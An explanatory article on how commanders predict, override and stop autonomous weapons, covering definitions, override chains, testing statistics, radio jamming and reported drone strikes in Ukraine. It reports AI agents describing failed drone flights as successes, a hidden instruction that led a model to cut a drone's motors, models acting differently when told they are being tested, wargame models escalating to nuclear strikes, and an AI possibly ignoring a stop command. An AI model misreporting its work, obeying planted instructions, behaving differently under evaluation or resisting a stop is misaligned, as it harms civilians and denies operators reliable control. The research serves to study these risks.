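# Human Control of Autonomous Weapons: Predicting, Overriding and Stopping Systems That Act Against Commander Intent

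## What it means for a commander to control a weapon

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets by itself after a person has switched it on. Armed forces have owned a few kinds for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft or to hunt radars, and some newer drones use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise what they attack. Because an autonomous weapon doesn't wait for a commander to approve each shot, the commander can control it only by setting limits beforehand and by stepping in, if there is a chance, once it is operating.

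### Autonomous weapons and the loop

The US Department of Defense, in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one which, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying a particular target or a specific group of targets for attack. A weapon that engages only what an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, even if it is a drone that flies itself across a country to strike the chosen building. A weapon that can select and engage targets without a person's approval is autonomous, even if someone watches it throughout and could stop it at any moment. The directive calls a weapon supervised in this way an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

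States have not agreed on a common definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the American one may change. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June to update the directive and ordered a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

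Lawyers and engineers more often describe these arrangements by where the human stands in the weapon's decision loop. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon needs a person's approval for each engagement. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), the US Army lawyer Matthew Miller puts GPS-guided bombs in this category because they steer themselves to a target that a human has selected. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can call it off. Miller's example is the Patriot, an American air-defence system, which in its automatic mode selects and fires at targets unless the operator aborts the launch. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene in individual attacks after activation. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars in this way from the early 1990s. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a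 July 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

Terms such as "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are useful but imprecise. According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the think tank CSIS published shortly before the 2023 revision, Pentagon policy had never used the phrase "human in the loop". The terms also describe how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security reports that, by its chief executive's account in 2023, the operator still made the final decision on each target. And because the terms concern approval, a human can be in the loop without being able to override the weapon. For example, a pilot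 who chooses the target for a GPS-guided bomb generally cannot call the bomb back after releasing it.

### The control problem, and what control is

AI researchers had been asking a more general version of the commander's question. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it the control problem, which is how people who build a machine far more capable than themselves can make sure it does what they want. He divided the possible solutions into those that limit what the machine can do and those that shape what it is motivated to do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell emphasized the second. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) interprets his *Human Compatible* (2019) as saying that the machine's intelligence is less of a difficulty than matching its objectives to human intentions.

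Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control of machines well below the level of Bostrom's superintelligence, which no fielded weapon resembles, and that much of the writing on the subject never establishes what control is. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or any one of several such states. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner has not shown control over the draw, because they could not win reliably. Similarly, a commander whose drones guard a crossing that no enemy ever approaches has learned very little about whether the drones are under control, because the crossing would have been safe without them.

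The definition is useful for weapons because it does not require steering. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company, which controls the delivery of its parcels without driving the trucks. Similarly, a commander can control a weapon without aiming it if four requirements are met.

1. **Setting and resetting goals.** The commander must be able to choose aims and to change them. If a ceasefire begins at midnight, an order to sink boats has to lapse at midnight too, and a commander who cannot reach the weapon can form the new goal but cannot pass it on.
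2. **A working control loop.** Something must sense the situation, decide what to do and intervene, then sense again to find out what the intervention changed. With an autonomous weapon there are two such loops, a fast one inside the machine and a slower one made up of the people supervising it.
3. **Enough capacity to meet disturbances.** The cyberneticist Ross Ashby called this requisite variety in 1956. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do in operation, and only the latter counts. A stop button adds nothing if standing instructions keep the operator from pressing it.
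4. **Aligned subsystems.** Whatever the parts of the system pursue must contribute to the goal of the whole. A drone whose software scores success by vehicles destroyed is aligned with a commander who wants a road closed only for as long as destroying vehicles is the way to close it.

The third and fourth requirements conflict, because a weapon with more freedom to adapt can cope with more surprises but can also stray further. Chin and colleagues regard this trade-off as common wherever one party acts through another, and they conclude that control is never absolute. Control also always applies to a particular goal. A commander can be fully in control of one goal, such as closing a road, while having no control over another that matters as much, such as sparing the people who live beside it.

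For military purposes, the weak part of the definition is the word "reliably", whose meaning Chin and colleagues deliberately leave to the context. This matters little for a thermostat, but for a weapon somebody has to decide how many wrong attacks are too many. The Department of Defense does not set a number. Its directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean minimizing the risk by never attacking anything.

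### Orders and the intent behind them

Commanders have always worked through others, and Miller stresses that they control an operation as a whole without directly controlling each shot. They usually do this through rules of engagement, limits on area and time, lists of places that nobody may attack, and a requirement to ask a higher level of command before a strike that could seriously harm civilians. In talks on the law of autonomous weapons, American diplomats similarly argue that the aim should be to ensure that a machine helps carry out its commander's intentions.

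*Commander's intent* is the purpose and limits a commander has in mind for an operation, and any particular order expresses only part of it. Armies teach officers to state the purpose along with the task because orders go out of date. Suppose a lieutenant is ordered to occupy a hill in order to protect a bridge, but arrives to find that the enemy has bypassed the hill and is closing on the bridge. A good lieutenant goes to the bridge and reports the change as soon as possible. The US Army calls this style of leadership mission command, and the German army practised it earlier under the name *Auftragstaktik*. Armies use it because subordinates see things the commander cannot, there may be no time to ask, and waiting for new orders puts an army at a disadvantage.

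The permission depends on much that nobody writes down. The lieutenant has trained with the commander's other officers, knows without being told that the bridge is not worth a massacre, and will have to answer for the decision later. A machine is given much less, perhaps a description of the target, a search area and a time window. Software that plans from instructions in ordinary language can also be given a statement of purpose, but it may not weigh that purpose as the lieutenant would.

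A weapon can therefore follow an order and serve its intent, do only one of these, or do neither, which gives four cases. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the formation may have scattered by the time the drones arrive. To illustrate the four cases, we can assume that the order is to destroy those tanks and attack nothing outside a marked area, and that the intent is to keep the tanks from a road junction without killing civilians or friendly troops.

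| | Serves the intent | Defeats the intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows the order** | The tanks are still on the open road, and the drones destroy them there. | The tanks have hidden between the houses of a village inside the marked area. The drones hunt them down one by one and kill villagers. |
| **Breaks the order** | The crews have climbed out and are surrendering. The drones hold their fire. | The drones cross the boundary in pursuit of similar tanks and hit a friendly column. |

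The village case is hard for a supervisor because everything on the screen matches the order. It is also unclear whether the order still applies. Just Security treats it as an open question under the Pentagon's rules whether permission to attack a particular formation extends to its tanks once they have dispersed. The surrender case is hard because commanders would like drones to disobey when they should, but the freedom that lets drones spare a surrendering crew could also let them cross a boundary. An army that cannot yet predict which they will do has reason to give a machine less latitude than it gives a lieutenant.

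None of the four cases involves a breakdown. The drones that hit the friendly column may have crossed the boundary because their planning software treats it as one factor to weigh among several. If so, they worked as designed. In a malfunction, a sensor dies, a fin jams or a line of code crashes, and the weapon no longer works as designed. Engineers can look for such faults by comparing the weapon with its specification, but they cannot find a gap between order and intent this way, because the specification may contain the same gap. The Department of Defense uses the word "failure" more broadly, to cover human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as malfunctions. Both a malfunction and a faithfully executed bad order can lead to what the department calls an "unintended engagement," which it defines by the result, as the use of force against people or things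 that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

A commander can also misuse a weapon that is under control. If a commander wants to shell a market and the weapon shells it, the weapon has done what the commander ordered and intended. The commander is responsible for the wrong, and courts, superiors and the law of war exist to deal with it. Better control over weapons does not prevent such a crime and may make it easier to commit.

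### What an override has to get through

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (2026) sums up part of the White House standard as AI that is "steerable to the commander's intent, and controllable when it drifts". Steering is largely a matter of what happens before launch. Controlling a weapon that has drifted takes an *override*, meaning any human intervention that changes or cancels what the machine is doing, and an override has to pass through a chain of four links:

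1. Someone foresees or notices the error.
2. That person decides to act while there is still time.
3. The command arrives at the weapon.
4. The machine complies.

The probability that an override works is the product of the probabilities that each link holds, given that the earlier links held. If each of the four links holds 90% of the time, the override works about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Making one link perfect raises this only to about 73%, and if any link always fails, so does the override. A commander who foresees an error before launch can build a limit into the weapon, so the decision is made early and the command doesn't have to be sent later. The weapon must still obey that limit, which is the fourth link. In a simple machine, this depends on engineering. In a more capable one, it may also depend on the machine's disposition to accept correction, which AI researchers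 call corrigibility.

In a hypothetical case, eight armed drones patrol a river crossing. One operator, on the loop, watches all eight by radio from a post some kilometres to the rear. The drones are ordered to attack any military vehicle that starts across after dark. The commander's intent is to keep the enemy on the far bank until the brigade has withdrawn, without harming the villagers who use the same crossing. That night, a group of villagers flees the fighting in two abandoned army trucks. The drones correctly classify the trucks as military vehicles, and the nearest drone turns to attack. Unless the commander thought of abandoned trucks beforehand and wrote the order differently, the villagers will live only if the operator notices who is in the trucks, on one feed out of eight, and decides to stop the attack before the drone fires. The stop command must then get through any enemy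 jamming, and the drone must break off its attack run.

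## Why an autonomous weapon's behaviour is hard to predict

Some weapons are fairly easy to predict. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes early radar-hunting weapons such as the Harpy as predictable because their tracking functions are simple. An officer who knows what the seeker responds to can work out most of what it will attack. Weapons that recognise targets by machine learning are harder to predict because nobody writes the recognition rule. Engineers show the software many labelled examples and adjust it until its answers match the labels. The result is a very long list of numbers that nobody can read as a rule.

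### The objective is only a proxy

Engineers cannot load a commander's intent into a machine, so they give it a proxy, something it can measure that usually goes along with the intent. At the river crossing, "military vehicle starting across after dark" was a proxy for "enemy unit trying to cross". On most nights, both descriptions would have fit the same trucks. The drones could not detect that the descriptions no longer fit the same vehicles, because they had only the proxy.

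Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) recorded a harmless case in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*. They connected language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to drone autopilots and gave each model its mission in a paragraph of plain English, mostly in simulation. When a model sent a command to fly somewhere, the server between the model and the autopilot returned "success" as soon as the autopilot accepted the command, before the drone had moved. Models then sent the next command as if the drone had arrived, without checking. The largest class of failed flights, which contained 20, included this mistake.

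Testers rely on proxies too. One mission was to take off, hold for about ten seconds and land. The scoring checked only the height and the landing, and all 110 trials passed. When Ramos Silva and Burke also measured the hold in the same flights, only 26 were within two seconds of the requested time. On one of the two autopilots, eight of the eleven models had passed at least 90% of the routine missions, but only one did once the hold was counted. Anyone who had seen only the original scores would have expected the drones to follow their instructions.

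### Unfamiliar ground and deceived sensors

Machine-learning software works best in situations that resemble its training examples. Distribution shift occurs when the situations it meets in use differ from those in training and testing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that performance can then fall sharply, even when a person would expect the differences not to matter. Their example is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Training a weapon on many landscapes does not fully prevent this, because engineers who keep tuning it against trials in temperate Europe can improve its performance there while making it worse elsewhere.

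*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 anonymised tactical scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. Every model did best in conventional wars between states, which Li and colleagues think dominate the training texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the decisions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.84 in those wars and 0.61 in "hybrid" conflicts, where it is often unclear who is fighting. The same model scored 0.85 in open country and 0.64 in towns. Towns and irregular wars are hard for people as well, so unfamiliarity probably explains only part of the drop. Still, a commander who had tested the model only in the desert would greatly overestimate how well it would do in a city. Weapons without language models can also misclassify what they detect, as Patriot batteries did when they shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

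An enemy can also create unfamiliar situations on purpose. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the military analyst Paul Scharre describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. For six days, Marines walked around so that engineers could train a system to detect people. Then eight Marines tried to reach the sensor without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled along under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. They could evade it without technical knowledge of the software, by guessing what its training had left out.

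### What a clean test record shows

Armies usually deal with uncertainty about a weapon by testing it. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong thing in a fraction *p* of its engagements. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean tests, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

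Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A weapon that completes 300 tests without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of 1%, or ten wrong engagements in a thousand.

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon gets at least 99.9% of engagements right, testers need 2,995 tests with no failures. This is the smallest *n* for which 0.999ⁿ is no more than 0.05. If one test fails, they need about 4,740 tests in total.

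Ramos Silva and Burke's drones had a geofence, a boundary enforced by the server, which blocked all 62 commands that would have taken a drone outside it. From that count alone, the geofence's true failure rate could be as high as 4.7%. But a geofence is ordinary code, so engineers can also check its logic line by line. They cannot check a neural network this way, so the case for relying on a learned target recogniser depends far more on test counts.

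The number of tests is also easy to inflate. Flying over the same range on 3,000 clear afternoons is closer to one test than to 3,000. If an update changes how the weapon recognises targets, the earlier tests are evidence about the old software.

The arithmetic holds only if engagements in war come from the same pool as the tests, but an enemy who adapts helps to choose the engagements. If a detector fails on one scene in a thousand and the enemy finds out which, the enemy can stage that scene every night. The failure rate in the field will then be close to 100%, even though every test result was accurate. The system in Scharre's story could have passed 2,995 tests on walking Marines and still have missed the box. Testers should ask people to play the enemy, because this uncovers weaknesses. But 300 failed attempts to fool the weapon do not put a 1% limit on its failure rate in war, since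 nobody knows how likely the real enemy is to try something the testers did not.

### Orders given in words

Some designs put a language-model agent above the autopilot. The agent is a large language model connected to tools, and it plans and acts over many steps toward a goal given in words. The commander then has to predict how the model will interpret the order. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) distinguishes misinterpreting a task from interpreting it correctly but carrying it out badly.

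A system can misunderstand even a short order. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a speech recogniser transcribes the operator's words and a small language model selects one of 13 actions and the drone or team to perform it. With clean synthetic speech in 11 accents, the better version of the system identified the action 91.5% of the time. It got both the action and the addressee right only 70.5% of the time, and 62.9% with background noise. The recogniser tended to write "too" for "two" and "read" for "red". The system is designed to ask for confirmation when the model's confidence is low, so the drones would not have carried out every misheard order.

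A model can also follow an order's wording but miss its purpose. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) reports a trial of four small models on ten mission orders. Some of the models sent several agents to a site's east gate and left the other gates uncovered. A guard commander might not think to forbid this, because few human guards would do it. One model, Gemma-2B, handled all ten orders correctly, so the failure is not inevitable.

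An operator also cannot rely on the agent to report what went wrong. Of the 124 flights that failed in Ramos Silva and Burke's trials, the models reported 62 as successes. A script with no language model flew the same routine missions more reliably. The models were useful mainly when nobody could specify the task in advance, such as finding the nearest hospital and flying there, a mission they passed in 37 of 51 trials. These results illustrate the trade-off between freedom and control that Chin and colleagues describe.

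A language model also gives the enemy a new way to attack a weapon, by planting instructions in the text the model reads. In simulated drone trials, Ramos Silva and Burke hid an instruction to cut the motors in the models' input text. With reasoning mode off, Grok 4.20 cut the motors in all ten trials, though the drone was on the ground each time. With reasoning mode on, it refused every time. An army that tested the model in one setting and fielded it in the other would have wrongly predicted its response to this attack.

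Language models may also behave differently when their input indicates that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, from 0 to 100. Each model judged 32 combinations of forecasts about success, public support, casualties and cost, ten times each. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one added sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. The probability of success was the most influential factor for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties were the most influential for 12 with it. Chupilkin does not take this as evidence of deception, and the added sentence was unusually explicit. Even so, 2,995 tests without a failure put an upper limit on the failure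 rate in use only if the model behaves in use as it did in the tests.

Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the United States used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, in support of human decisions. They argue that companies mostly test models in static settings, and that these tests poorly predict what happens when operators have seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs.

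### What the wargames measure

Several groups have tested language models in crisis games that people had also played. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in total, with teams simulated by three OpenAI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9 actions, respectively. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the simulated teams' choices.

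Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have not obviously become easier to predict. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models and groups of students the same briefings and menus of options in four crisis simulations. In the first round, the models matched the students' choice in 25% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In the second round, they matched it in only 16% to 33%. The menus had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. A mismatch is not necessarily a mistake by the model, since students do not always choose well and two groups of them would sometimes disagree. But by the second round, knowing what a person would do was almost no help in predicting what the model would do.

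Other studies compare the models' choices with the law of war. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models, and all three attacked civilian objects. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm in later turns than in early ones, so a short test would have underestimated the harm they would accept. In WARBENCH, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a lawful recommendation in 92% of the cases where a legal constraint applied, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 31%. In most violations, the model also failed to recognise that a constraint applied.

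The weak results of the small models matter because a drone that must work without a communications link has to carry its model on board. Engineers often compress models to fit, by storing their numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues did this to Llama-3.2-3B, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%, so testing the original model is a poor guide to how the compressed version will behave. The exact scores call for some caution because the three language models that did the marking, using checklists written by experts in military law, were also among the nine models tested.

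A model's past conduct can also mislead. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival states in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In two of the deadline games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini's state. A commander who trusts a weapon because of its clean record makes much the same inference. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, and 21 games is a small sample.

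Much smaller changes can also alter a decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running the same prompt again, changed models' choices. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave nine models the same nuclear standoff scenario in different languages. Some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

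Some researchers attribute the escalation to the models, and others to the texts the models learned from. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect the objectives. In their games, two nuclear-armed states run by AI players kept finding ways out of a border crisis until the analysts told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, after which nuclear strikes began. League and Dawson do not claim to have settled the question, because they ran each version only a few times and let the players write their own moves, whereas Payne offered a menu. If they are right, this is another case of the proxy problem, since the objective covered the border but left out the wish to avoid a nuclear war, which any human general would have taken as given. It would also be fairly good news, because a commander can rewrite an objective more easily than retrain a model.

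### The comparison with human soldiers

The predictability of an autonomous weapon should be judged against that of human soldiers rather than against perfection. Commanders do not fully predict soldiers, who panic, misread maps and sometimes commit atrocities, but armies still deploy them. League and Dawson would similarly judge AI players in wargames against human play. A machine may well meet this standard for a narrow task such as shooting down incoming missiles, but it compares less favourably with humans on broader tasks.

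Commanders predict subordinates largely by imagining themselves in the subordinate's place. This works because they share a lot of unwritten background, as the commander and the lieutenant did in the bridge case. Subordinates still make mistakes, but mostly familiar ones. A tired sentry may miss a man crawling through grass, and a commander can plan for that, but the sentry will notice a cardboard box coming up the road. Language models share some of this background because they have learned from human writing. The best of them matched Solopova and colleagues' students about half the time in the first round, but the second round suggests that this shared background can soon prove insufficient.

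Copies of a program are also more likely than soldiers to make the same error at once. Suppose 100 soldiers are guarding 100 roads, and each has an independent 1% chance of firing on an ambulance. On average one of them will, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. If 100 copies of a program that fails on 1% of scenes guard the roads instead, and the same kind of ambulance comes down every road, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance of no attacks and a 1% chance of a hundred. As League and Dawson point out about wargames, every copy of a model has the same biases, and running it a thousand times only measures those biases more precisely.

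Soldiers' mistakes are not fully independent, because soldiers catch fear from one another and act on the same bad intelligence. Drones with the same software won't always make the same mistake either, since they see a scene from different angles and language models vary from run to run. When Ramos Silva and Burke repeated 17 successful flights, 14 succeeded again. Mixing models from several companies should make shared faults less common, though perhaps not by much, since Solopova and colleagues found that the models agreed with each other slightly more than with the students. One advantage of a shared fault is that a single update can remove it from the whole fleet, but the army has to find the fault before the enemy does.

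Soldiers also have a reason to hesitate because they must answer for their decisions, and a commander can count on that to some extent. The threat of a court-martial has no such effect on a drone. An essay from the Hoover Institution proposes tracing responsibility back through the weapon's life, from political decisions and design to testing and training, as investigators do after an air crash. That would give the people who build and buy weapons a reason to be careful, but they must take that care before launch and can prepare the weapon only for situations they thought of. A soldier at the crossing who saw children in the back of an army truck would have had a reason not to fire, even if nobody had mentioned abandoned trucks.

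## Stop commands and the communication link they need

To stop a mistake that nobody foresaw, a person has to send the weapon a command after launch, usually by radio. At the river crossing, the operator may see the villagers in the trucks and press the stop button in time, but the command still has to travel from the console to the right drone along a path called the override channel.

### From the console to the drone

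The console first turns the button press into a short message addressed to one drone and attaches a code that proves who sent it. In a simple scheme, the console and the drone share a secret key, and the console computes the code from the message and the key. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the message if its result differs. The message also contains a counter so that an enemy can't record a genuine stop command and replay it later. An enemy who captures the key can write commands that the drone will accept. A more ordinary failure is that the drone has an outdated key and rejects a genuine command.

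The console then transmits the message, and the enemy may jam it by broadcasting noise on the same frequency. Distance favours the jammer, because an attacking drone is often closer to the enemy than to its operator, and the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the operator is 15 km from the drone, a jammer is 1.5 km from it, and both transmit with the same power through similar antennas. At the drone, the noise is stronger than the command by a factor of

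(15 / 1.5)² = 100

The operator can counter jamming with an antenna aimed at the drone, or with a radio that hops between frequencies in a secret order. If the radio hops among 1,000 channels, a jammer that does not know the order must spread its power over all of them. The command is then ten times as strong as the noise on the channel in use. A stop command also contains far less data than a video stream, so the console can repeat it many times a second.

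Jamming affects the video less than the commands, because the video travels from the drone to the operator. The operator's receiver is about as far from the jammer as from the drone, so pictures may keep arriving after commands have stopped getting through. The operator at the crossing could then watch the drone attack the trucks without being able to stop it.

Terrain can break the link even without enemy jamming. Most drone radios need a clear line between the two antennas. Over flat ground, with the operator's antenna two metres up, the curve of the Earth hides a drone 15 km away once it drops below about five metres. Trees and houses hide it much sooner. Drones descend to attack, so the link tends to fail in the last seconds, when the operator can see a mistake most clearly. A relay drone or a satellite can get around the obstacle, but it adds some delay, so a stop command may arrive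 after the explosion.

Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine. An enemy needs the key to spoof a well-protected stop command, but can spoof most civilian satellite navigation without a key because the signals carry no proof of origin. A drone that obeys an order to return home may therefore fly somewhere else. Both sides in Ukraine have reason to find other ways to navigate. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes a sensor that Ukrainian researchers recovered in October from a Russian Geran attack drone. The sensor measures the Earth's magnetic field for navigation.

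Finally, the drone must carry out the command by breaking off its dive, cutting its motors or disarming its warhead. This fails if the drone has already released its bomb, or if the command must pass through a computer that has crashed. An AI model in charge of the drone might also receive the command and not comply, which a better radio would not fix. The operator cannot always tell which of these has happened. If no acknowledgement arrives, for example, the enemy may have blocked the command or only the reply.

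### A stop button the enemy would like to press

A commander wants a stop command to work from any console, at any time, even when the equipment is damaged. But each extra console is another place where the enemy could steal a key, and if the receiver is always on, the enemy could send it a false command at any time.

This worry kept kill switches off American nuclear missiles. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who says that missiles on test flights usually carried explosives that controllers could set off by radio if a missile strayed. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, refused to fit these explosives to operational missiles because it feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to detonate them all in flight.

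The same device works on test flights. In July 2011, controllers destroyed an unarmed Minuteman 3 after it developed a fault soon after launch from California (Space.com, *Air Force Destroys Ballistic Missile After Launch Failure*, 2011).

The physicist Sherman Frankel (1990), in *Aborting unauthorized launches of nuclear-armed ballistic missiles through postlaunch destruction*, argued that operational missiles should have such a device too, as a safeguard against accidental or unauthorised launches. He said it would need a way to detect the launch, a control centre to receive the warning and decide what to do, a destruct signal, and a message telling other countries what was happening. He thought designers could secure the system against an enemy who tried to use it on authorised launches.

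Frankel was probably right about the codes, since nobody can guess a long random key. But General Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command had also worried about "knowledge agents", people who knew enough to disable the weapons from inside. Good codes do not stop a spy who has the key, and a single secret that could disable every missile would be worth almost any effort to steal.

Each drone matters less, but the enemy captures drones far more often. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone … killed 3 civilians* (2026) reports that experts in Ukraine could view the terrain images stored in a Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 because its computer was not encrypted. They could have read an unprotected key the same way.

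Designers can limit the damage by giving each drone its own key. Digital signatures are better still, because the drone stores only the key for checking commands, while the key for signing them never leaves the console. Designers can also give the stop command a separate key. An enemy who steals the stop key can waste a sortie but cannot send the drone against a new target. More people can therefore reasonably hold the stop key than the attack key, as long as no single key stops the whole fleet.

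### What the drone does in silence

None of this helps if the enemy blocks the channel. Designers therefore have to choose a lost-link behaviour before launch, and the drone has to apply it even though it generally cannot detect whether a jammer, a hill or its operator's death caused the loss of contact.

| Lost-link behaviour | What it is good for | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Saves the drone for another mission. | The enemy can follow it to the launch site or spoof its navigation, and it carries live explosives back over friendly troops. |
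| Loiter | Gives the link time to recover. | The drone is exposed and uses up its battery, after which it needs another behaviour anyway. |
| Land | Ends the flight without an explosion. | Civilians may find a live warhead, and the enemy may find the computer. |
| Self-destruct | Keeps the drone out of enemy hands. | The blast and debris fall on whoever is below. |
| Continue the mission | Makes jamming pointless. | Nobody can stop the attack, even if a ceasefire has begun or the target was wrong. |

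An enemy who cannot forge commands can still trigger the drones' lost-link behaviour by jamming the link. The enemy can destroy every drone within the jammer's range if the drones are programmed to self-destruct when they lose contact, or collect them if they are programmed to land.

This gives armies a strong reason to choose "continue the mission". Suppose an army flies 1,000 missions, of which 10 will need a stop command, and jamming cuts the link in 300 missions, including 3 of those 10. If the drones continue when they lose the link, three wrong attacks go ahead. If they abort, the army prevents those three attacks but also loses 297 good missions. With light jamming that cuts the link in only 10 missions, the army would abort only those 10. In both cases it loses an average of 99 good missions for each wrong attack prevented, but the enemy can raise the share of missions aborted from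 1% to 30% by jamming more heavily.

The calculation assumes that missions that need stopping are no more likely than others to lose their link. In a town with many jammers and civilians, they may well be more likely to lose it, which would make aborting on link loss more worthwhile.

Designers can make a weapon's response to losing contact depend on the stage of the attack. A drone might return if it loses contact while searching, but continue if the operator has already approved the target. Designers can also make permission to attack expire unless the operator renews it.

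### How jamming changed drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has pushed drone makers towards that compromise. Most drones there used to need constant control by an operator, according to Charter 97's *NYT: AI Enters The Battlefield In Ukraine* (2026), and jamming or terrain often cut the link just before impact. Terminal guidance makes the drone semi-autonomous, so it can finish its attack without the link. The operator picks a target on the video, the software locks on to its image, and the drone steers itself for the last stretch. But if the link drops after the lock, the operator cannot call the drone back.

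Jamming makes human control harder but not impossible, and removing the operator is only one response to it. Both armies fly drones that unspool a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands that radio jammers cannot block, though the fibre adds weight and can snag. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia has also put mesh networks into its long-range attack drones. Each drone passes on signals for the others, so a message can go around a break. A link built to help an operator hit a target could also carry a stop command. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine: Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* describes armed Ukrainian ground robots that held front-line positions under remote control for 45 days in late 2025.

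Two reports in 2026 described drones that killed without a human decision on the final target. The earlier attack reportedly took place near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and attacked them. The only source for this claim is the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

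Nobody watched the attack, because the drones sent back no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The claim is plausible, since the technology existed, but the evidence for it is weak. A drone maker has a commercial reason to tell such a story, and the later flights could not show what the ten drones had ignored or missed.

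The evidence is better for the drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, killing three civilians. Meduza's article summarises a New York Times investigation based on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. They had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The experts said the code showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. An operator apparently sent it to the petrol station and left it to pick out a target there, such as a propane tank.

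The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody could have called the drone back, but not that it chose its own target, because a missile that flies to fixed coordinates does not need a link either. The claim that it did depends on the code, which reached the public through officials of a country at war with Russia. Reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone used in the fatal strike.

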